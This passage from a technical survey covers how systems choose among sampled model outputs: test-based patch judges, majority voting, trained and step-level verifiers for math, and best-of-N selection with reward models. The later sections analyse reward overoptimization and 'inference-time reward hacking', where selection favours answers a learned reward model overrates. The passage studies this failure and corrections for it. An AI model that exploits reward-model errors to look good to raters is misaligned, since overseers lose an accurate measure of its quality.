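Some selectors are designed to pick patches that pass the tests. Sunkaraneni and colleagues, for example, tell the judge in their comparison prompt that "Aesthetics, ambition, and visible effort are not relevant." This is appropriate for measuring how many correct patches a selector can find, but a maintainer who has to read and support the code would also care about clarity and avoiding unnecessary changes.

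Raghavendra and colleagues' checklists include some of these concerns, and the checklist scores mostly agreed with the tests. Patches that passed typically scored between 0.85 and 1, while many that failed scored around 0.4 to 0.5. The AUROC was 0.886, but it appears to be calculated on patches pooled across issues, which can inflate it.

They also examined patches from a subset of 100 issues that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. GPT-5 classified 54% of the checklist's objections as useful. Most of these concerned a root cause or an unusual case that the patch didn't address. The other 46% were not useful, for example because the checklist required one particular solution. The projects' own patches also lost points when they changed different files from those the checklist specified.

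The 54% refers to objections to patches with low checklist scores, so it doesn't measure how many passing patches are defective. GPT-5 also graded the patches originally, and its grades may contain the same mistakes as the checklist. Reviews by the projects' maintainers would be stronger evidence of whether these patches were good enough to use.

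## Mathematical problems: voting, trained verifiers and the cost of their mistakes

A mathematical problem usually has one right answer, often a single number, which many chains of reasoning can reach. Solutions are easy to compare by their final answers, whereas two patches for the same bug rarely match line by line. A selector can therefore count how often each answer appears without evaluating the reasoning, and researchers can grade thousands of candidates by checking their answers against the known one.

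### Adding up the ways to reach an answer

Language models usually write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every derivation that ends in it:

p(answer | x) = sum of p(derivation, answer | x) over all derivations that end in that answer

Ranking complete outputs by probability uses only one term of this sum at a time. Suppose a model can reach the correct answer, 42, in five ways, and a wrong answer, 36, in only one.

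| Final answer | Derivations | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (correct) | 5 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 36 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Many others | Many | Below 0.05 | 0.45 |

The most likely answer is 42, even though the most likely single derivation gives 36. No program can list every derivation, but sampling draws each one in proportion to its probability. Out of 40 samples, we would expect about 16 to end in 42 and six in 36. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, draws samples this way and returns the most common final answer. It is MBR selection with a utility of 1 when two final answers match and 0 when they differ.

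Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, tested voting on several benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They showed each model eight worked examples and sampled 40 solutions per problem.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA, 137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
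| PaLM, 540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

In one problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In two sampled solutions it reached the correct answer, 25, once by computing 60 − 20 − 15 and once by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20.

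Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the full probability the model gave that solution. This scored 59.9% on GSM8K with PaLM, only slightly better than greedy decoding. Correcting the probabilities for length raised the score to 74.1%, about the same as the plain vote, because the corrected values were so close together that the weights hardly mattered. They also averaged the corrected probabilities for each answer instead of adding them, which removes the effect of the number of votes. Accuracy fell to 22.1%, which shows that almost all the useful information was in the vote count.

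Beam search did not help either. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding and 16.1% with a beam of ten, while a vote over ten random samples scored 25.3%. A beam keeps outputs that resemble one another, so it finds fewer different ways to solve the problem.

### When the most common answer is wrong

As the number of samples grows, voting increasingly favors the answer the model is most likely to reach. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.30 and one wrong answer has 0.35. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over enough samples is almost certain to be wrong. The correct answer wins if it gets more votes than any other answer, even without a majority, so voting works best when the model's mistakes are scattered across many different answers.

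When many samples misread the question in the same way, they can agree on a wrong answer and win the vote, just as programs can agree because they all start counting at position 1. A large share of votes is still a useful sign, since Wang and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with accuracy across questions.

Counting votes also requires recognizing equal answers. A program that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different splits the votes for the correct answer. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that voting became much less accurate as the program that matched answers made more mistakes. Voting doesn't work directly on proofs, because they have no short final answer to count.

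### The GSM8K verifier

A verifier can in principle pick out a correct solution that few other samples agree with. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known early example. It also introduced GSM8K, a dataset of about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems, each requiring two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.

They trained the verifier in three steps:

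1. They trained a GPT-3 generator on the written solutions for two passes through the training set.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one correct or wrong by its final answer.
3. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict these marks from the problem and the solution.

The generator's training was stopped early because longer training made its samples too similar. The share of problems it solved with a single guess kept rising, but the share it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes through the training data and then fell.

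At test time, the verifier scored 100 new solutions per problem, and the system returned the highest-scoring one. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter generator without one, so adding the verifier helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. Wang and colleagues list the larger model's accuracy as 35% without a verifier and 55% with one. Verifiers trained on too few problems did not help, probably because they memorized answers before they learned to recognize sound reasoning.

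A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on rough cues rather than checking the solution thoroughly. In one of their examples, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars so that Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The 6-billion-parameter verifier's top-ranked solution gave Jeff 400 dollars instead of the correct 80.

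With the smaller model, accuracy rose up to 400 candidates per problem and then declined. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline to wrong solutions that scored very well. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of a generator's solutions are correct and score 0.90, 79% are wrong and score 0.20, and 1% are wrong but score 0.99. The system selects a correct solution only if the pool contains at least one and no wrong solution that scores 0.99. With N candidates, the chance of this is 0.99^N − 0.79^N, which is 20% for one candidate, 81% for ten and 37% for a hundred.

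Taking a vote among several high-scoring solutions reduces this risk, because one wrong solution with a high score can no longer decide the answer by itself. Cobbe and colleagues got the best results from a vote among the top three to five of 100 solutions, or about the top 30 of 3,200.

### Scoring each step

Labels based on the final answer have two weaknesses. They count a solution as correct even if two errors cancelled out, and they do not show where a failed solution went wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues addressed both in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) by having people label individual steps. They compared an outcome verifier, which learns from final answers and gives one score to the whole solution, with a process verifier, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. The process verifier's score for a solution is the product of these probabilities:

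score = p(step 1 correct) × p(step 2 correct) × … × p(last step correct)

If all ten steps of a solution have a probability of 0.98, the score is 0.82. If nine steps have 0.99 and one has 0.30, the score is 0.27, although the steps average 0.92. The product also lowers the scores of long solutions, much as the summed log-probability does, so thirty steps at 0.98 give 0.55. Lightman and colleagues also tried using the lowest step probability as the score, but the product worked best.

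The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K. Labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of the solutions had wrong final answers but high scores from the current process verifier, so each of those was certain to contain a mistake the verifier had missed. In a smaller experiment, labels on solutions selected this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen ones.

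The process verifier picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems when it chose among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem from a GPT-4 generator. The outcome verifier was only slightly better than voting, and the process verifier's lead over both grew with the number of candidates. Lightman and colleagues also tested on recent exams that were too new to appear in the models' pretraining data, with 100 candidates per question.

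| Exam | Questions | Voting | Outcome verifier | Process verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The outcome verifier did worse than voting on all three AP exams. Its overall lead comes entirely from the AMC, a harder mathematics competition on which the most common answer was usually wrong.

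The two verifiers had learned from different solutions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of step labels. To isolate it, Lightman and colleagues trained small verifiers on identical solutions, using the large process verifier to label them instead of people. The verifiers trained on step labels selected better at every amount of training data. Part of their advantage came from catching solutions that reached the right answer through a faulty step. An outcome verifier also improved when its labels came from the large verifier, which rejects such solutions, instead of from a check of the final answer.

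Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have since looked for substitutes. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), they have built step labels automatically and trained step verifiers with formal verification tools. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a verifier that reasons through a solution before predicting whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only that prediction, but the verifier also gets better at judging steps, since checking them helps it predict the outcome.

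A step verifier is a learned model, so its accuracy may not carry over to unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing step verifiers typically fail on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, where they do worse than a general language model prompted to criticize each step.

### Coverage grows while selection levels off

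In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried three ways of choosing an answer: voting, taking the solution that a reward model scored highest, and weighting the votes by those scores. Over the same range, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

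Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that this model solves an average problem in the set 27% of the time. The selector closed 24% of the gap between this baseline and the oracle with 100 samples, and 20% with 10,000. The extra 9,900 samples mostly added correct solutions that the selector did not choose.

The accuracy of voting levels off as samples are added because the vote settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer has a probability of 0.2 and the correct one has 0.01, more sampling makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A verifier does not have this limit, but in this example it has to pick out the roughly one solution in a hundred that is correct.

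Correct solutions usually contain valid reasoning that a verifier could recognize. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions that reached the listed answer and found valid reasoning in 96. Three of the other nine came from a problem whose listed answer was wrong. The model was therefore rarely guessing, even on problems it seldom solved.

Proof checkers avoid the selection problem. If the model writes its proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, a program can check every step, so any gain in coverage becomes a gain in accuracy. This requires a formal statement of the problem, which ordinary word problems don't have.

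By 2026, stronger generators had left little room for reranking to improve scores on the benchmarks in these studies. Tomihari and Ichikawa tested Gemma 4 31B on Lightman and colleagues' 500 test problems, now a standard benchmark called MATH-500. The model scored 98.6% with a single answer and 98.4% when a verifier chose among three. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a harder competition, choosing among three raised the score from 73.3% to 76.7%, a difference of one problem.

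Selection still matters on harder problems and with weaker generators. Working with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, Kim and colleagues trained a verifier that reads the hidden states of all the candidate answers together. It can use both agreement between candidates, as voting does, and information about each answer that voting ignores. With 64 candidates, it improved accuracy by up to 6% in relative terms over strong alternatives. It took 0.006 seconds to judge 16 candidates, while a method in which a language model reasons about which solution is best took about 130 seconds.

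### How a verifier's errors limit accuracy

Iyengar gives a formula for the accuracy of a system whose verifier accepts or rejects each candidate. The system returns one accepted candidate at random, and fails if there is none. Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct, t the probability that the verifier accepts a correct candidate (the true-positive rate), and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one (the false-positive rate). The share of accepted candidates that are correct, called the precision, is

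precision = pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

With N candidates, the chance of returning a correct one is the precision times the chance that the verifier accepts anything:

accuracy = precision × [1 − (1 − s)^N], where s = pt + (1 − p)f

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and accuracy approaches the precision, no matter how high coverage gets. The table uses a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

| Candidates | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Accuracy, p = 0.2 | Coverage, p = 0.02 | Accuracy, p = 0.02 |
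|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.16 |

On the harder problem, 98 of every 100 candidates are wrong, and the verifier accepts about ten of them along with about two correct ones. When correct answers are this rare, a verifier mainly needs to reject wrong ones. Accepting every correct candidate would raise the precision only from 0.16 to 0.17, while reducing the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise it to 0.65.

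The formula assumes that candidates for the same problem are independent, with the same p, t and f for each, so the verdict on one gives no information about the verdict on another. But real candidates often repeat the same wrong answer, and a verifier that accepts it once will probably accept it again.

Like the coverage formula, this one applies to one problem at a time. If every MATH problem were equally hard for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 27% success rate would give 96% coverage with ten samples. Iyengar calculates 61% from the actual success rates. Coverage is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

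Adding more verifiers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. For a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted the answer. If the judges erred independently and each accepted 30% of wrong answers, this would happen for about 1% of wrong answers.

Taking a majority over more verdicts can even lower precision. Suppose a judge accepts each correct answer 80% of the time. It always rejects half of the wrong answers and accepts each of the others 60% of the time, so f = 0.3. If half the candidates are correct, one verdict per candidate gives a precision of 0.73. With a majority over very many verdicts, the judge accepts all the correct answers but also every wrong answer that it accepted 60% of the time, so f rises to 0.5 and precision falls to 0.67. Iyengar found that real judges met the condition for this decline on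 MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions.

In this formula, drawing more candidates never lowers accuracy if the verifier only accepts or rejects them. If the highest-scoring candidate is returned instead, accuracy approaches the share of correct solutions among those with the very highest scores as the pool grows. That share can be lower than the precision over all accepted candidates. It is zero in the invented example with deceptive solutions scoring 0.99, so a larger pool eventually lowered accuracy.

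### Flipping a verifier's verdicts on purpose

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) measured the effect of such errors directly. The one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 generated 32 solutions to each of 512 GSM8K questions. A program that compared each final answer with the known one served as a perfect verifier. Hou then randomly reversed a chosen share of its verdicts and selected from the same solutions again.

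| Selection method | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.209 | 0% |
| Perfect verifier (oracle) | 0.772 | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 0.531 | 57% |
| Majority voting | 0.455 | 44% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 0.287 | 14% |
| Checking only the answer's format | 0.213 | 1% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 0.211 | 0% |

A verifier that was right 90% of the time lost more than two fifths of the possible gain, and one that was right 70% of the time did much worse than voting, which needs no verifier. In reinforcement learning, the 10% error rate did no measurable harm, probably because training averages over many of the verifier's judgments, while selection depends on the one answer chosen.

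Flipping 10% of the verdicts gives t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. With the average success rate of 0.209, the formula predicts an accuracy of 0.70, well above the 0.531 that Hou measured. Differences in success rate between questions probably explain much of the gap. Suppose half the questions had a success rate of 0.40 and the other half 0.02. The average would be 0.21, but the precision would be 0.86 on the easy half and 0.16 on the hard half, or 0.51 overall.

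Hou's random flips are also easier to correct by voting than a trained verifier's mistakes. The flips don't depend on what a solution contains, so identical wrong answers are accepted or rejected independently, and a vote among the accepted solutions would cancel many of the mistakes. A trained verifier tends to repeat its mistakes on similar solutions, which a vote would not fix.

### Predicting the reasoning from the answer

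A verifier helps most when correct solutions are outnumbered, since voting already picks the right answer in most of the other cases. Korman (2026) measured the two situations separately in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*. The generator, Qwen3-0.6B after reinforcement learning on checked answers, solved 82% of GSM8K problems with a single sample. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a model trained only on written solutions would need 10^16 parameters to reach 80%.

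Korman's verifier is an inverse model. It reads the problem and a candidate's final answer, then computes how probable the candidate's reasoning is:

score = mean log-probability of the reasoning, given the problem and the answer

The idea resembles Coder-Reviewer, which computes the probability of an instruction given a program. At first, the inverse model tended to ignore the answer, which is very short compared with the reasoning. Korman therefore added a penalty to its training. If ℓ₊ is the average score of the correct solutions to a problem and ℓ₋ that of the wrong ones, the penalty is

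max(1 − (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋), 0)

When the correct solutions average −0.4 and the wrong ones −0.9, the penalty is 0.5. The penalty is zero when the correct solutions' average is at least 1 higher than the wrong ones'.

Korman tested the verifier on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The table covers only problems whose 32 samples included both correct and wrong answers, so an oracle would score 1.

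| Problems | Number | Random choice | Voting | Inverse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, all | 3,483 | 0.561 | 0.753 | 0.969 |
| Countdown, correct answers in the minority | 1,387 | 0.196 | 0.388 | 0.929 |
| Countdown, correct answers in the majority | 2,096 | 0.816 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| GSM8K, all | 472 | 0.638 | 0.754 | 0.765 |
| GSM8K, correct answers in the minority | 141 | 0.217 | 0.193 | 0.383 |
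| GSM8K, correct answers in the majority | 331 | 0.848 | 0.997 | 0.927 |

On GSM8K, the inverse model solved about 27 more problems than voting where correct answers were in the minority, and about 23 fewer where they were in the majority. The overall difference is small enough to be due to chance. Ranking by the generator's own log-probability scored 0.631, slightly worse than choosing at random.

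The Countdown result is much stronger but less useful in practice. A Countdown answer is a complete arithmetic expression, which reveals most of the solution, while a GSM8K answer is just a number. A calculator could evaluate the expression and check it against the target, so this task doesn't need a learned verifier.

Because the inverse model scores each solution separately, the system can save samples by stopping at the first solution whose score passes a threshold, whereas voting requires several answers to agree. With about two samples per GSM8K problem, the threshold rule scored 0.747, compared with 0.694 for a vote that stopped early. With about four samples, the gap was smaller, at 0.752 compared with 0.746.

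### Is the verifier selecting or solving?

A strong model that judges a weaker model's solutions might simply work out the answer itself and pick the candidate that matches. The weaker model's work would then add nothing. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests for this by giving the verifier the same questions with and without the candidates. The difference is called the Selection Increment:

Selection Increment = accuracy when choosing among candidates − accuracy when answering alone

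The questions were about long videos, not mathematics, but the test would work for any problem the verifier can also answer. Qwen3.5-27B wrote eight answers per question, and a second model also watched the video and chose one. On Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 questions with six options each, a random sample was right 55.6% of the time, voting 58.9% and an oracle 78.8%. The best verifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 62.0%, closing 28% of the gap between a random sample and the oracle.

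| Verifier | Answering alone | Choosing among candidates | Selection Increment | Compared with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 | +2.8 |

The candidates helped the weakest verifier most because it had much to gain from a better model's answers. Counting votes without this verifier would still have worked better. A large Selection Increment therefore doesn't indicate a good verifier, and a gain over voting doesn't show that the candidates contributed much.

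On TempCompass, another video benchmark, Muse Spark chose the correct answer 87.2% of the time, 7.9 points better than voting. It did about one point better when it answered without seeing the candidates, so generating them wasted computation. On VRBench, where voting was already right 91% of the time, both Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the vote. No verifier improved on voting when the vote was right more than about 87% of the time.

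A verifier can also return an answer that none of the candidates gave. The usual scoring counts this as a successful selection if the answer is right, so a system could exceed the oracle. The figures above use this scoring. Under a stricter rule that credits only answers from the candidates, the best margin over voting on Video-Holmes was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

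Phi-3.5-Vision was also biased toward the first option on the list. On EgoSchema, a set of five-option questions, it chose option A up to 8 percentage points more often than A was correct. The excess came from single-letter replies. When the model answered in the requested format, the bias was no longer significant.

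## Chat answers chosen by a reward model

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. Two explanations of inflation can both be accurate, yet one may be clearer or closer to what the user wanted. Developers therefore ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict their choices. Best-of-N selection then returns the candidate that the reward model scores highest.

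Without a test, researchers can't measure a pass rate, so they report average quality on some scale, or the win rate, which is how often people or a strong judge prefer the chosen answer to an ordinary one. An oracle here would always pick the candidate that people like best.

### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. As in CodeScaler, the difference between two scores determines the probability that people prefer the first answer, through a formula from 1952 called the Bradley–Terry model. If people preferred y₁ to y₂, the training loss for that comparison is

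loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))]

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other answer and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons.

The loss depends only on score differences, so adding five points to every answer to one prompt would not change it. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't mean the first answer is better. This doesn't affect best-of-N, because it compares answers to the same prompt.

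### How far best-of-N moves from the generator

Best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by N × u^(N−1), where u is the share of the generator's draws for the same prompt that score below that answer. The factor N is there because any of the N draws could produce the answer, and u^(N−1) is the probability that the other N − 1 all score lower. With N = 16, the highest-scoring answer becomes 16 times as probable, and an answer that scores above half of the draws becomes about 0.0005 times as probable.

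The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the generator is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-N returns. The average of log u over those answers is −1/N, which gives

divergence = log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, this is about 1.8 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Since e^1.8 is about 6, a chosen answer is typically about six times as probable under best-of-16 as under the generator alone. The divergence measures how much selection changes the distribution of answers, not how much the answers improve. A reward model that gave every possible answer a fixed random score would produce the same divergence.

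The formula assumes that no two draws tie, so it is an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the exact divergence can level off while the formula keeps rising. For example, if a generator can give only two answers, each half the time, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large N becomes.

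### Why the highest score is usually too high

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe a "winner's curse" in best-of-N, similar to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. An answer can rank first because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and usually both contribute.

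Suppose that a score equals true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a standard normal distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an answer with a known score. When both averages are zero, it is

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Here half the variance in scores comes from differences in quality. The highest of 100 scores averages 3.5, so the chosen answer's quality averages about 1.8, and the rest is error. An oracle that always chose the best answer would gain 2.5.

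| Candidates | Divergence bound (nats) | Gain in true quality | Oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The reward model captures 71% of the oracle's gain at every N, so errors of this kind reduce the gain from selection but never make a larger pool harmful.

The result changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than huge differences in quality. Under a standard normal distribution, an error above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million draws. Under a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails, an error above 30 occurs about once in a hundred draws. With Cauchy errors and normal quality, choosing the highest-scoring of two candidates raises quality by 0.24 on average, but choosing the highest-scoring of 100 raises it by only about 0.06. A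 pool of 100 usually contains an answer with an error large enough to give it the top score whatever its quality.

Real errors also often depend on the answer's content. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on comparisons in which the longer answer was always better. It may keep rewarding length in answers far longer than any in its training data, where extra text no longer helps. Drawing more candidates makes the system more likely to find such an answer.

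### The "gold" reward model experiment of 2022

Measuring this decline with human raters would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labeled pairs of answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 generator. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then used the smaller models to select answers and scored those answers with the gold model.

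Average quality first rose and then fell as N grew. With d as the square root of the divergence, the curve was close to

gain in gold score = d × (a − b × d)

The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how soon the reward model's errors cancel the gains. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b), and selection becomes worse than a random draw beyond d = a/b. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 candidates.

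Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000. The location of the peak varied. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so their errors offset the gains from selection more slowly. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

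For a single question, the gold score changed less regularly as the number of candidates grew. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, a 12-million-parameter reward model selected "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100, it selected a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. With 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55.

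That last score illustrates the design's main weakness, which is that the gold model is also learned and has its own errors. The experiment measures how far one reward model departs from another, and the two may share mistakes that people would notice. The experiment also leaves out cases where human raters choose an answer that only looks good.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model for the gold scores and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained model, they found the largest gain with up to 8,192 candidates.

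This best gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That quantity rises by only 40% from 600 comparisons to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, the plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, but a gain proportional to the number of comparisons fitted badly. The same pattern held when added noise reversed a third of the labels.

Their theory also suggests that the divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt. The divergence of best-of-N grows with log N, so N can grow roughly in proportion to that number.

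### When is best-of-N the best method?

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that best-of-N is optimal for any N if the reward model ranks every pair correctly, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. The paper also shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

Real reward models make mistakes, and as with the GSM8K verifier, even rare ones matter in a large pool. Suppose one answer in 1,000 gets an undeserved top score and the reward model ranks all the others correctly. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the reward model looks almost perfect in pairwise comparisons. But the chance that a pool contains at least one rises from 1.6% with 16 answers to 63% with 1,000.

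Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, turn this trade-off into a bound on the win rate. Let ε be the average disagreement between the reward model and true quality on random pairs of answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the win rate that best-of-N loses relative to a better source of answers is at most

N × ε + the part of the better source that N draws cannot reproduce

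The first term grows with N because best-of-N can make a misjudged answer up to N times as probable. The second shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to include a very good answer. Sriraman and Block prove that when N balances the two, no other method that only samples and scores answers can guarantee a much better win rate.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, reached a less favorable conclusion by measuring average quality instead of win rate. If ε is now the typical size of the reward model's errors, best-of-N can lose on the order of ε^(2/3) in average quality even with the ideal N, while the best possible method loses on the order of ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, the losses are 0.01 and 0.001.

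The results differ because one terrible answer can lower an average a lot but counts as only one loss in a win rate. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the more natural measure because people supply only comparisons, which don't show how much better one answer is. Win rate is reasonable for ordinary chat, but average quality seems the better guide where a rare bad answer could do serious harm.

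Khalaf and colleagues go further and argue that true quality changes direction at most once as N grows, so a search for the best N will find a single peak. Their theorem covers any bounded measure of quality, which seems too broad. If average quality rises and falls repeatedly among the highest-scoring answers, it can also rise and fall repeatedly as N grows. The claim holds when average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

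### Corrections that limit the damage

The simplest correction, from Sriraman and Block, is to draw N candidates and return a random one from the highest-scoring 1/M of them, instead of always returning the top one. With M = 20, the system chooses from the top 5% whether it draws 1,000 candidates or 10,000, so a misjudged answer can become at most about 20 times as probable as in ordinary sampling. They prove that this removes the decline at large N while keeping the guarantee of a well-tuned best-of-N, although M still has to be chosen.

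Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-N, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). A small λ makes the choice almost random, and a large one gives ordinary best-of-N. They used 12,600 answers to each of 800 general instructions and very small reward models with 44 million parameters. In cases where ordinary best-of-N eventually produced worse answers as N grew, choosing either λ or N well kept quality near its peak. Some reward models' scores matched the gold model's so poorly that any selection based on them made the answers worse.

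Huang and colleagues' method follows the principle of pessimism, which means distrusting high scores where the reward model is unlikely to be right. It sets a threshold for each prompt and never returns an answer that scores below it. Above the threshold, an answer's chance of selection rises linearly with its score, so a single extreme score cannot dominate the selection. In their main experiments, they tested the method on questions with known answers. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K compared with a single answer from the generator, Phi-3-Mini.

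| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM, 7B | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Changing the reward model mattered much more than changing the selection rule. Pessimistic selection turned a loss into a small gain with the weakest reward model but added nothing with the two strongest. The comparison also favors pessimistic selection, because Huang and colleagues report it at its best setting, whereas best-of-N used a fixed number of candidates.

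Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize each unusual answer separately. They train a small network to predict the reward model's hidden states on typical answers from the generator. Its predictions are poor on answers unlike those it has seen, so they use its error as a warning sign:

corrected score = score − λ × (prediction error)²

With a Llama generator of 3 billion parameters and the OASST reward model, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the accuracy of the reward model's choices fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, or to 11.0% with the penalty. Ignoring the reward model and returning the most typical answer worked far better, with 22.1% accuracy at 512 candidates. The penalty can therefore reduce the harm from a bad reward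 model without making that model worth using.

These are reasoning tasks, where the right answer often looks like the generator's other answers. In chat, an unusual answer may be the best one, and a penalty on unusual answers could remove it.

An ensemble scores each candidate with several reward models and combines the results. In the earlier example with normal errors, averaging four reward models with independent errors would raise the gain of the best of 100 from 1.8 to 2.2. If half of each model's error variance came from mistakes they all shared, the gain would be only 2.0. Shared mistakes are likely because reward models, like translation metrics, often learn from similar data. Khalaf and colleagues list ensembles among the corrections researchers have tried with varying success.

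### Length, style and flattery

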